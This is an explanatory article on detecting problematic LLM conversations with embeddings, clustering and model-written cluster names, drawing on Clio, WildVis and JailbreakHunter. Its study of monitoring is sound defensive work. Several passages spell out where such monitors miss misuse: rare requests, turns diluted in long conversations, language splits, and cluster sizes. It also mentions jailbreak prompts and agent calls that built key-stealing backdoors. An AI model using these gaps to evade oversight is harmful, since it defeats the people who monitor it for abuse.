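# Visualising LLM prompts and responses to find problematic interactions

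## What a map of LLM traffic shows and who uses one

A map of LLM traffic is a picture of the conversations people have had with a large language model (LLM), a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes replies to text. Each point represents one conversation or a group of them, and conversations about similar things lie close together. People who run or study these models have far more conversations than anyone could read, so they use such maps, and the lists and trees that usually come with them, to decide which conversations to read.

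Suppose an investigator at a chatbot company has a million stored conversations and time to read 500 of them. She suspects that some users are getting the model to write phishing messages (emails that trick people into handing over passwords). If 2,000 of the conversations contain such requests, a random sample of 500 will include one on average, and more than a third of the time it will include none. Searching for the word "phishing" will find only the users who type it, and a user can get the same email by asking for an urgent notice from a bank. She needs a way to choose 500 conversations that are more likely to contain these requests.

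### From stored text to a map

A user's prompt and the model's response make one exchange, and a conversation is a sequence of exchanges. The company logs these conversations, and the logged prompts and responses of a deployed model are its traffic.

To compare texts by meaning, software first turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how alike two lists are is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions.

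A made-up example with embeddings of only two numbers shows how similarity is calculated. Prompt A asks for an urgent bank notice that gets customers to type in their passwords, and its embedding is (3, 4). Prompt B asks for a fake security alert with a login link, and its embedding is (4, 3). Prompt C asks how long to roast a chicken, and its embedding is (4, −3). Treated as vectors, all three have length 5. The similarity of A and B is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, and that of A and C is (3×4 − 4×3) / (5×5) = 0. A and B are therefore close together, though they share hardly any words. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Embeddings mostly capture subject matter, so a leaflet teaching bank staff to spot fake alerts would probably be close to A as well. Closeness to a bad conversation is therefore only a reason to read something.

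Clustering groups conversations whose embeddings lie close together. Projection reduces each embedding from hundreds of numbers to two, so each conversation can be plotted as a point. An overlay colours the points by a facet, an attribute extracted from each conversation, such as its language or whether an automated classifier flagged it as likely to break a rule. An investigator might then notice a cluster about urgent account notices, see from the colours that the classifier flagged a fifth of its conversations, and start reading there.

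### Known problems and unnamed ones

Someone who already knows what she is looking for may be better served by search than by a map. *WILDVIS* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presented a tool with both, and its misuse examples relied on the search page. An earlier study had described journalists using a chatbot to reword other people's articles. Deng and colleagues searched for a fragment of one prompt quoted in that study and got one conversation back. Clicking the user's hashed IP address (a scrambled form of the network address) then brought up all 15 conversations from the study. Keyword searches took about half a second on average.

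Even the case they offer as newly discovered misuse came from a search, which required someone to think of the search term first. They searched conversations containing personal information for "Visa Officer" and found a user, apparently at an immigration firm, who had pasted in clients' sensitive details.

Classifiers are also an alternative to a map, since they can score every conversation for a harm that someone has already defined. For known problems, the map's advantage is probably that it helps analysts find variants. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) plotted 666 published jailbreak prompts (prompts worded to get a model past its safety restrictions) alongside users' conversations, so that an analyst could look at the conversations near them.

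Keywords and classifiers are poorly suited to finding problems that nobody has named, because someone has to tell them what to look for. The clearest example comes from *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes the system that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, built to group and title its own traffic. One large cluster consisted of requests from many different accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier reading one conversation at a time would have had nothing to flag. The requests stood out because there were so many of them and they looked so alike. When staff looked into the accounts, they found a coordinated operation and removed it.

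Tamkin and colleagues describe this as finding "unknown unknowns", which slightly overstates it, because a map can reveal only the unknown problems that recur. A cluster needs many similar members, so the method is not useful for a rare event such as a single case of extreme misuse, as they acknowledge. It also cannot prove that some behaviour is absent.

### What counts as a problem, and how much of it there is

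A problematic interaction may be harmful or wrong. A well-written phishing email is harmful even though the model did exactly what the user wanted. An invented court case in reply to a polite legal question is wrong, but a toxicity filter would not be expected to flag it. An interaction can also be both. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid people to provoke Anthropic's models into bad behaviour, and found a cluster of 916 attempts to extract personal information. Some of the addresses that the models supplied appeared to be made up.

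Whether researchers are looking for harm or error also determines which conversations they keep. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of responses that failed their users, excluded every conversation tagged as adversarial or explicit before drawing its sample of 100,000, whereas someone looking for harm would have started with those conversations.

Prevalence is the share of all conversations that have a given problem, which in the investigator's case is 2,000 in a million, or 0.2%. Recall is the share of those problem conversations that a method finds. Suppose the map leads her to a few promising clusters, and 300 of the 500 conversations she reads turn out to be phishing. The map has been a very good guide to what to read, since picking 500 at random would have found about one. But her recall is only 300 out of 2,000, or 15%. She can't work this out from the 300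 finds alone, because she would have the same 300 if prevalence were 0.03% and she had found every case.

Real datasets raise the same difficulty. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, ran OpenAI's moderation classifier over a million conversations, and it flagged 5%. They warned that its recall might be low and expected the true share of harmful content to be higher. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, ran two classifiers over another million conversations. Detoxify, an open-source tool, flagged 8.12% of user prompts and OpenAI's flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. At least one flagged 10.46%. Hand checks suggested that most of the flags raised by only one classifier were right. If all of those were right, OpenAI's classifier had a recall of at most 58% (6.05 out of 10.46), since both tools may have missed other toxic prompts.

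### Who looks, and at which conversations

Safety teams at the companies that run the models have the most complete view. At Anthropic, a small number of authorised staff can trace a suspicious cluster to the accounts behind it and ban those accounts. Engineers who build products on top of a model tend to care more about wrong responses, and they can inspect their own logs. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), for instance, announced traces (step-by-step records of what software did) for programs that use Claude.

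OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, but outside researchers mostly cannot see commercial traffic. They work instead from public datasets, mainly the two whose flag rates appear above. Both come from free websites where anyone could chat without an account after agreeing that the operators might release the conversations.

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat (2024 release) |
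|---|---|---|
| Collected | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Distinct IP addresses | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Models | 25, about half of the conversations with Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5-Turbo (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) |
| Exchanges per conversation | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Prompts OpenAI's classifier flagged | 3.08% (sample of 1,000) | 6.05% |

The users in these datasets are not representative of the public. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models side by side, and Zheng and colleagues describe most of its users as hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest systems. WildChat's two chatbots were hosted on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhao and colleagues suspect that IT workers and members of the Reddit forums where the link circulated are overrepresented among its users,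 and that anonymity attracted conversations people would avoid on a service that identifies them.

Conversation topics differ between datasets. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, 61.9% were creative or assisted writing, and the full dataset includes many requests for image-generator prompts. LMSYS-Chat-1M has more conversations that test what a model can or will do. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, with programming a fairly small share. On Claude.ai, the largest category in 2024 was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. Commercial services also differ from one another, so no single dataset could represent them all.

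Habits differ as well as topics. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counted nearly 95% of the users in WildChat's enlarged release as having a single conversation. The count relies on IP addresses, so some of these users are presumably the same person on a new connection. Histories from ChatGPT users' own accounts had nearly twice as many turns per conversation as those of WildChat's heaviest users. The enlarged release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only the conversations from before September 2024, because after that the daily counts fluctuate wildly and much of the activity does not look like conversation.

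How much this matters depends on the task. Jin and colleagues point out that people attempt jailbreaks more often on anonymous public sites than on commercial platforms, and they treat this as a reason to look for new jailbreaks on the public sites. That seems right, because an unusually high density of misuse helps anyone collecting examples, though it makes the data unsuitable for estimating how common misuse is elsewhere. An analyst's questions may not carry over from one dataset to another either. Anthropic (2026) reported that some questions outside researchers had tested successfully on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to Claude traffic. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) fairly describes WildChat as unrepresentative but likely the best public dataset available.

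### How the maps developed

The early maps showed attacks that researchers had commissioned. Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from Anthropic's models. They took an embedding of each transcript from inside one of the models and projected the embeddings onto a plane. They coloured each point by how successful the attacker judged the attempt to be, and labelled the clusters by hand. Requests for advice on violence appeared to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. Some clusters were unexpected, including a small one of subtle attempts to obtain misinformation. But the map could only contain attacks the crowdworkers had thought of. The dataset had no requests for a model to play a malevolent character, which staff found to work when they tried their own attacks. A year later, Zheng and colleagues studied ordinary users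 instead. They sorted the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters and had GPT-4 name each one from the 100 prompts nearest its centre. Most of the prompts concerned coding and software, and three clusters were unsafe. Two more contained many near-identical prompts that looked like the output of scripts, which someone reading scattered samples might easily have missed.

In 2024 such pictures became tools that other people could use. In July, JailbreakHunter let an analyst go from a map of suspicious conversations to a single prompt. WildVis followed in September with a searchable map of both public datasets, after visitors from 962 IP addresses had used a preliminary, search-only version over the summer. Both tools worked on public data, while Clio, which Anthropic published in December, worked on the private traffic of a commercial service. Clio used a language model,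 Claude, for most of the work. Claude extracted the facets, titled the clusters and helped to arrange thousands of them into a tree, at an estimated cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. According to an update on the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company had renamed the system Anthropic Insights by August 2026, and that year it also ran the first studies that outside research groups had designed for the system.

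## Choosing the conversations and the text to compare

Before any of these tools can group conversations, someone has to choose which conversations to load and which part of each to compare. Later steps cannot recover anything left out here.

### Sampling conversations or responses

Even a company that holds all of its own traffic usually maps only a sample. To survey what people do on Claude.ai, Tamkin and colleagues picked a million conversations at random and gave Clio each transcript up to its latest turn. To compare languages, they picked responses at random, kept only the latest one picked from each conversation, and gave Clio the transcript up to and including that response.

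Suppose a log has 900 conversations with one response each and 100 with ten responses each. If each response has a one-in-ten chance of selection, the sample will include about 90 of the short conversations. The probability that at least one response from a long conversation is selected is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so the sample will include about 65 of the long ones. Long conversations are a tenth of the log but 42% of this sample. If 155 conversations were sampled directly, about 15 or 16 would be long.

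The additional long conversations help someone looking for misuse that takes several turns to develop, but many of their transcripts are incomplete. Suppose every long conversation turns harmful in its sixth exchange. A transcript reaches that exchange only if the sample includes one of the conversation's last five responses, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. So about 41 of the 65 transcripts contain the harm and 24 end before it. On a large service, the sampling fraction would be far smaller, so hardly any conversation would be sampled twice and about half of the long transcripts would end before the harm.

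The analyst still has 41 harmful transcripts to read instead of 15 or 16, but she can't use them to estimate prevalence, because 41 out of 155 is 26% and the true figure is 10%. Direct sampling is better for that purpose, and Tamkin and colleagues used it when they compared Clio's harm scores with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers.

A small sample will also contain few examples of a rare problem. The map in WildVis shows only 1,500 random conversations from each dataset, because Deng and colleagues wanted browsers to draw it smoothly. If a problem occurred in 0.2% of conversations, like the phishing requests in the investigator's log, it would appear as about three dots per dataset. When a user searches for a word and fewer than 100 of the displayed conversations match (the default threshold), the tool searches the full dataset and adds matches to the map.

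Sometimes an operator can't sample conversations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied agents, which are models that use tools to do things such as run code or send messages. Other companies' software calls Claude through Anthropic's API, and Anthropic can't reliably tell which of those requests belong to the same session, so its researchers sampled 998,481 individual tool calls. This favours long tasks even more than sampling responses does, because an agent that edits a file 200 times has 200 chances to appear and nobody removes the duplicates. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and Anthropic acknowledges that such work is over-represented.

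Single calls are also hard to interpret. In one of the riskiest clusters, calls built backdoors for stealing access keys and disguised them as ordinary software features. Anthropic believes many calls of this kind came from safety tests, but it could not check this without the full sessions. It can reconstruct whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding product, but that limits the analysis to one product.

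### Screening by topic

An analyst interested in one subject can filter the conversations before grouping them. In the months before the 2024 US general elections, Anthropic had a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, judge whether each conversation related, even loosely, to US politics, voting or the election. Clio then grouped only those that did. Some of the clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the US political system. Others led Anthropic to run Clio again, do some manual reading and remove accounts, mostly for producing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

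Screening helps because it makes a small problem a larger share of the data. Suppose 20,000 conversations in a log of a million concern the election, and in 200 of those the user asks for testimonials from invented voters. If the software divides the full log into 200 clusters, the average cluster has 5,000 conversations, and the testimonials will probably end up in a group about politics or product reviews. If it divides only the 20,000 election conversations into 200 clusters, the average cluster has 100, and the testimonials could easily form a cluster or two of their own.

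The words "even loosely" were a sensible choice because they make the screener less likely to reject relevant conversations, which the analyst would then never see. They may also let in more irrelevant conversations, but those will probably end up in irrelevant clusters that the analyst can ignore. The screener might still reject some of the most interesting conversations. For example, a user who asks for fifty short biographies of retired teachers in Ohio may be preparing fake accounts for a campaign, but the request doesn't mention politics. Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's summaries and clusters by hand, but they don't report the screener's accuracy.

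Filtering by an existing classifier has the same weakness. Jin and colleagues describe a test of JailbreakHunter in which an expert filtered LMSYS-Chat-1M down to the English conversations with GPT-4 that OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged. That left 399 conversations, few enough to explore by eye, but the map left out any jailbreak the classifier had missed.

### Which words stand for the conversation

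In one of the long conversations from the invented log, the user spends five exchanges on a bank's customer newsletter, with branch opening hours and mortgage rates. The sixth prompt is "Now one saying their account locks tonight unless they confirm their password here," and the model writes a complete phishing email. The last four exchanges return to the newsletter. This conversation's position on a map depends on which text the software embeds.

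| Text embedded | Sixth prompt | Sixth response | Likely neighbours on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt only (WildVis) | Absent | Absent | Newsletter requests |
| All prompts joined (JailbreakHunter) | A small part of the text | Absent | Newsletter requests |
| Summary of the overall request (Clio) | Present if the summary mentions it | Present if the summary mentions it | Newsletters or fraudulent emails |
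| All responses joined | Absent | One email among ten texts | Marketing copy |
| Each exchange separately | Present | Present | Nine points among newsletters, one among fraudulent emails |

Deng and colleagues chose the first prompt because embedding the whole conversation gave less intuitive clusters in their preliminary experiments, though they report no figures for this. Most conversations in their two datasets are short, which limits how much text this choice leaves out, but it leaves out a lot in longer ones. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) counted the distinct content words that users typed over whole conversations. In conversations with at least five prompts, the first prompt contained a median of 24.5% of those words in a commercial dataset and 18.2% in PRISM, a public research dataset.

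The final prompt did no better, at about 18% in both. Low shares like these are mostly due to length, so they are not evidence that users changed the subject. Tannenbaum showed the effect of length for final prompts by comparing them with random draws of the same number of words. The missing words can still matter, because in more than 70% of these longer conversations the final prompt left out something the user had mentioned earlier, such as a budget, a location or a correction.

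Cutting conversations off after a few turns is a compromise. In *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) had a model assign each of 202,590 donated conversations to one of OpenAI's 24 topics. They showed the model only the first five exchanges of each conversation to limit the cost. That cut-off would have excluded the phishing email, which came in the sixth exchange.

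Jin and colleagues join all the user's prompts and embed the result, as Zheng and colleagues had done. The joined text includes the sixth prompt, but the other prompts dilute its effect on the embedding. As a simplification, suppose that the embedding of the joined text is the average of the embeddings of ten equally long prompts, that each newsletter prompt has the embedding (1, 0), and that the phishing prompt has (0, 1). The average is (0.9, 0.1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to a newsletter prompt and 0.11 to a phishing prompt. If the last five prompts had all been about the phishing email, both similarities would be 0.71.

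Real embedding models also give extra weight to the text that comes first. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, varied their order, and measured how similar the document's embedding was to each article's own embedding. In both of the models they tested, the first article was represented best, and the second and third were usually represented worst.

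*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) found a similar bias in search over shorter passages. It sorted questions by where in a passage the answer began, and scored models out of 100 on how high they ranked the right passage. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 85 when the answer began in the first 100 characters and 71 when it began after the first 500. Two other models, voyage-3-large and NV-embed-v2, lost only two or three points, so the choice of model matters. Neither study used chat logs, but a joined conversation has a structure similar to the Wikipedia documents, so a harmful request in the middle of one probably also has less influence on the embedding.

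Some embedding models can't take in a long conversation. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a model with a limit of 8,191 tokens (pieces of words) because joined texts often exceeded the 256-token limit of a smaller one. It embedded five texts from each conversation: the first prompt, the first response, all the prompts, all the responses and the full transcript. This takes more computing, but if the embeddings of the first prompt and the full transcript are far apart, the conversation has probably changed course, which could be a reason to read it.

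Leaving out the responses matters most to someone looking for errors. If two users type the same legal question and one of them gets an invented court case in reply, a map of prompts puts both conversations at the same point. A map of responses may not separate them either, because an invented case can read just like a real one. Refusals also sound alike, so a map of responses could put a refused request for a weapon beside a refused request for a drug dose.

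To find harmful exchanges, a tool can leave responses out of the embedding and still use them in the overlay. JailbreakHunter colours each conversation by whether the moderation classifier flagged any of its responses. An expert examined one conversation in which the classifier had flagged a prompt in the second turn but no response until the sixth.

### Summaries that answer a set question

Claude reads each transcript and answers a question about it, and Clio embeds that answer instead of the user's words. For the request facet, the question is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The prompt requires an answer in English, in at most two sentences, without personal information or proper nouns. It also requires Claude to be specific about harmful content and to assume neither good nor bad faith. Tamkin and colleagues also supply the opening words of the answer, which keeps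 the summaries uniform.

Other facets need no embedding and become overlays. A simple program counts the turns, and Claude names the languages and scores how concerning the conversation is, from 1 (benign) to 5 (for example, explicit threats of violence).

The question determines which conversations are grouped together. If it were about the user's prompting style, a possibility Tamkin and colleagues mention, the newsletter user might be grouped with other people who give terse instructions. When the question is about the *overall* request, the summary can easily leave out an exception. Tamkin and colleagues checked the summaries by hand and found that the main fault was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations on several topics, though Claude tended to keep the more harmful ones. So the summary of the newsletter conversation might well mention a notice that collects passwords,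 but this isn't guaranteed.

The concern score gives a second chance to catch a problematic conversation, since Claude produces it separately from the same transcript. But if the map colours clusters by their average score, one conversation scoring 5 among 199 scoring 1 raises the average only to 1.02. The ban on proper nouns would also make a wave of emails impersonating one particular bank look like emails about banks in general.

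A single summary also works poorly when a conversation has two subjects. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) clustered conversations by model-written summaries of what the user wanted. One example summary, of a conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M, lists two aims: to understand a method of developing programs in stages, and to find the name for the time a factory takes to complete one production cycle. The embedding of that summary presumably falls between programming and manufacturing, where an analyst interested in either subject would not look for it.

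One remedy is to split conversations before embedding them. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) had a model divide each support chat by theme and extract the customer's separate concerns. It then removed repeated concerns within each chat and embedded each remaining concern separately.

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) split sessions of more than ten prompts by vocabulary. A prompt started a new "subchat" if it shared no uncommon words with the one before it, unless it was too short to judge. This turned more than 1.1 million prompts into about 395,000 subchats. The newsletter conversation has only ten prompts, so this rule would leave it in one piece. Splitting also changes what an analyst is counting, since one conversation can appear at several points on the map.

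### Why language can take over the map

When Deng and colleagues trained one projection on conversations in every language, Spanish, Chinese and Russian conversations formed clusters of their own. Embeddings reflect the language of a text as well as its subject, and language can be the stronger influence. Suppose an embedding had four numbers, standing for phishing, cooking, English and Russian. An English phishing request might be (3, 0, 4, 0), a Russian one (3, 0, 0, 4) and a Russian recipe request (0, 3, 0, 4). All three have length 5. The two phishing requests have a similarity of 9/25, or 0.36, while the two Russian requests have a similarity of 16/25, or 0.64. Real embeddings don't separate subject and language so neatly, but the effect is the same. An analyst who found the English phishing cluster would not find the Russian phishing requests next to it.

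To address this, Deng and colleagues trained a separate projection for each language and let users switch between them. The language part of the embedding is much the same for all conversations in one language, so the remaining differences are mostly about subject. However, a phishing campaign in five languages is split across five maps and may be too small to notice on any of them.

Analysing groups of conversations separately can also reveal local patterns. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella clustered topics country by country and found uses that OpenAI's general categories had hidden, including translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan.

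Clio summarises conversations in English, so requests in different languages appear on one map. A Russian phishing request and an English one should get nearly the same summary, and the analyst can still colour the map by language. The map's accuracy then depends on how well the model interprets the original text, and Tamkin and colleagues list slang and sarcasm among the things it may misread or miss.

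Conversations that switch language are harder for tools that embed the original text. When Schuhmacher and colleagues mixed languages within a document, the embedding still represented English articles well in later positions, but it represented German articles in those positions less well. If a user starts in English and makes the harmful request in German, that request would therefore be especially hard to find from an embedding of the whole conversation.

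### Agent traces

An agent may take hundreds of steps after a single instruction, so a reader can learn even less about what happened from the first prompt. PostHog's *Clusters*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring product, describes a setting that lets the customer group whole traces, single model calls or the results of automated evaluations.

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) embeds every step of a trace separately. Dar argues that having a language model read every trace is too expensive at production volumes. Clio's 2024 cost estimate includes $32.50 for reading 100,000 conversations, assuming 1,000 tokens each. At the same prices, reading 100,000 traces of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $2,500.

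A long block of code in a step can determine where the step's embedding lands, even if the code has little to do with what the analyst wants to know. Chat prompts have this problem less often. Step embeddings also lose the order of events at first. Reading a customer file and sending an email are both ordinary steps, and only the sequence shows that an agent has leaked the file. Dar restores the order by replacing each step with its cluster's label, which turns a trace into a sequence of labels that an analyst can search for unusual transitions. The newsletter conversation would become five newsletter labels, one label for account warnings and four more newsletter labels.

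Some newer tools for analysing failures describe what went wrong before they embed anything. *AgentCompass* (2025) first identifies the errors in each trace and then groups the errors. *ProbeAgent* (2026) embeds a short text that combines a summary of the failure with its cause, its trigger, the stage of the task and the action that would have corrected it. A failed flight booking and a failed database query can then appear close together on the map because both agents ignored an error message, even though the traces share almost no words. As with the election screener, though, any error that the first step misses will be absent from the map.

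## Grouping conversations and naming the groups

Once every conversation has an embedding, an algorithm sorts the conversations into clusters, and a further step names each one. An analyst with a million conversations will mostly see the names, so a phishing request that is put in a cluster called "Write customer newsletters" will probably go unread.

### How k-means works

Clio uses k-means, an algorithm that divides the data into k clusters, where k is a number the analyst chooses in advance. Each cluster has a centre, which is the average of its members' embeddings. The algorithm tries to make this sum as small as possible:

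J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and μ(i) is the centre of the cluster that contains it. The squared distance ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. If all embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.96 gives a squared distance of 0.08 and a similarity of 0 gives 2.

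Trying every possible division would take far too long, so k-means starts with k guesses for the centres and repeats two steps. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of the conversations assigned to it. Neither step can increase J, and the algorithm stops when no conversation changes cluster.

Suppose six conversations each have an embedding of only two numbers. Three ask for newsletters, two ask for recipes, and one asks how to open a neighbour's lock. The analyst sets k to 2, and the algorithm happens to start with its centres on conversations 1 and 5.

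| Conversation | Embedding | Squared distance to (1, 1) | Squared distance to (8, 3) | Cluster | Squared distance to new centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Newsletter | (1, 1) | 0 | 53 | First | 1 |
| 2. Newsletter | (2, 1) | 1 | 40 | First | 0 |
| 3. Newsletter | (3, 1) | 4 | 29 | First | 1 |
| 4. Recipe | (8, 1) | 49 | 4 | Second | 10 |
| 5. Recipe | (8, 3) | 53 | 0 | Second | 2 |
| 6. Lock | (5, 8) | 65 | 34 | Second | 20 |

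With the starting centres, J is 0 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 0 + 34 = 43. The first centre then moves to (2, 1), the average of conversations 1 to 3, and the second moves to (7, 4), the average of conversations 4 to 6. This reduces J to 34. In the next round, every conversation is still closest to its current centre, so the algorithm stops.

K-means can produce different clusters from different starting points, because it only improves on the division it has. In *TnT-LLM*, Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by running k-means ten times on conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They kept the run with the best silhouette coefficient, which is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

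### What happens to a rare conversation

The lock request is now in the recipe cluster. It fits badly there, accounting for 20 of the remaining 34, but k-means has to assign every conversation to a cluster. With a third centre, the request could have its own cluster and J would fall to 4.

In a large log, a stray conversation rarely gets its own centre. If all embeddings have length 1, no conversation can be more than 2 away from a centre, so giving a stray conversation its own centre reduces J by at most 4. Splitting a cluster of 5,000 ordinary conversations reduces J by 5 if the split lowers their squared distances by an average of 0.001. The stray conversation might still get its own cluster if a starting centre lands on it, but an analyst can't count on that.

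Density-based clustering leaves such conversations ungrouped. DBSCAN joins points that have enough neighbours within a set radius and labels isolated points as noise. Its successor, HDBSCAN, in effect tries every radius and keeps the groups that stay together over a wide range. In the example, a radius of 6 links all six conversations. As the radius shrinks, the lock request drops out at about 5.8, and the newsletters and recipes separate from each other at 5. The recipes stay together until the radius reaches 2, and the newsletters until it reaches 1. With a minimum cluster size of two, HDBSCAN would return the newsletters and the recipes as clusters and leave out the lock request.

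*BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) is a widely used pipeline built around HDBSCAN. It first reduces the embeddings to fewer dimensions with UMAP, a projection method that can also draw maps, because in hundreds of dimensions a point's nearest and farthest neighbours can be almost equally far away. HDBSCAN then leaves unrelated documents out of the clusters, which Grootendorst expected to make the cluster descriptions cleaner.

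When the lock request is left ungrouped, it is no longer hidden among recipes, but someone looking for misuse may still have to search through many other ungrouped conversations to find it. Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Induction*, compared their method with BERTopic on four collections of text and found that cluster-based topic models covered 77.7% of the examples on average. If the same share held for a log of a million conversations, 223,000 would be ungrouped, and one lock request among them would be about as hard to find as before.

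HDBSCAN has a clearer advantage with small, tight groups. With a minimum cluster size of 15, thirty near-identical requests in a log of a million could form their own cluster, provided a gap separates them from their neighbours. K-means would probably put them in a larger cluster unless k were very high.

### Why Clio uses k-means

Tamkin and colleagues chose k-means because it was efficient and worked surprisingly well on conversations, which they see as a continuum with few clean gaps. Requests for emails, for example, can range in small steps from a bank's newsletter to a payment reminder, then a late-payment warning, and eventually a fake warning that collects passwords. A density-based method could join this whole range into one cluster or discard its sparse parts as noise. K-means divides it into clusters of manageable size.

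The borders between the clusters are partly arbitrary. A different k, or different starting points, could put the fake warnings in one cluster or split them between two. Tamkin and colleagues also tried other clustering methods but published no measurements comparing them, so their preference is based on experience with their own data. They also did not publish their values of k, because these would help someone work out how much coordinated traffic they could send without it forming its own cluster.

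Ordinary use is probably closer to a continuum than scripted misuse is. A script that sends hundreds of versions of one prompt produces a dense cluster of embeddings, which HDBSCAN is designed to find. An analyst who cares most about scripts might reasonably run both algorithms, using k-means for the overview and HDBSCAN for the dense clusters.

### Naming a cluster by its words

Neither algorithm says what a cluster is about. BERTopic describes each one by its most distinctive words, which it finds with a formula called class-based TF-IDF, or c-TF-IDF. Grootendorst joins all the texts in a cluster into one long document and gives each word t in cluster c the weight

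W(t, c) = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / tf(t))

where tf(t, c) is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, tf(t) is the number of times it occurs in all clusters together, and A is the average number of words per cluster. The first factor rewards words that are common in the cluster, and the second penalises words that are common everywhere.

Suppose there are 200 clusters of 1,000 words each. The word "password" occurs 40 times in one cluster and only 50 times overall. Using natural logarithms, its weight in that cluster is 40 × log(1 + 1,000/50), or about 122. "The" occurs 60 times in the same cluster but 12,000 times overall, so its weight is 60 × log(1 + 1,000/12,000), or about 5. The cluster's description might be "password, account, urgent, bank".

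Naming a group by its keywords takes little compute and the result is easy to check, but the same keywords can describe both a phishing campaign and a bank's security training. Lam and colleagues saw this weakness when BERTopic described one topic in a set of toxic online comments as "women, power, female". A moderator can't tell from those words whether the comments attack women, defend them or discuss their careers.

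BERTopic can also merge the least common topic with the one most similar to it, repeating this until it reaches the number of topics the user sets. This makes a survey of what people talk about tidier, but the option is better left off when looking for unusual misuse, because it merges the smallest topics first.

### Naming a cluster with a language model

A language model can write a proper title for each cluster. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 typical members, the prompts nearest each cluster's centre. Clio gives Claude 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries from other clusters that are closest to its centre. Claude must write a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that fit the first set and distinguish it from the second.

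The summaries from outside a cluster matter most where many clusters are similar. Given only a cluster's own summaries, a model might name both a newsletter cluster and a fake-warning cluster "Write emails to bank customers", which fits both. Adding summaries from neighbouring clusters gives it a reason to mention the passwords. Claude is also instructed to name harmful subjects specifically, with "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as a good example.

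A harmful minority inside a cluster is unlikely to affect its name. If 2% of a cluster's conversations contain requests for phishing emails, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of them is among the 50 summaries. If one or two are, the instructions still tell Claude to write a name that reflects most of the statements. This is sensible for a title, but it makes a harmless name weak evidence that the whole cluster is harmless.

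### Building a tree of clusters

A large run of Clio produces thousands of clusters, still too many to browse. Tamkin and colleagues arrange them into a tree, from a few broad categories at the top to the original clusters at the bottom. They first decide how many levels the tree should have and how many clusters should be at the top, and make the number shrink by the same ratio at each level. With L levels, that ratio is

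(number at the top / number at the bottom)^(1/(L − 1))

With 1,000 original clusters, ten top categories and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1, so the middle level should have about 100 clusters. Clio builds this level in six steps.

1. It computes an embedding of each original cluster's name and description.
2. It uses k-means on these embeddings to form neighbourhoods that average 40 clusters each, because the full list may be too long for Claude to read at once. For 1,000 clusters, that makes 25 neighbourhoods.
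3. For each neighbourhood, Claude reads the clusters inside it and the nearest ones outside it, and proposes broader categories. The outside clusters help Claude avoid counting a theme twice, or missing it, when it crosses a border.
4. Claude merges duplicates among the proposals from all the neighbourhoods, aiming for about 100 distinct categories.
5. Claude assigns each original cluster to the category that fits it best. The software shuffles the list of categories each time so that their order doesn't influence the choice.
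6. Claude renames each category to match the clusters it actually received.

Clio then repeats the process on the 100 middle clusters to get the top level. Tamkin and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN and agglomerative clustering (which repeatedly joins the closest groups) for this step, but got worse results.

The fifth step can bring together some similar clusters that arbitrary borders separated. If k-means put two phishing clusters in different neighbourhoods, Claude can still place both in the same category, because it chooses from the whole list of categories.

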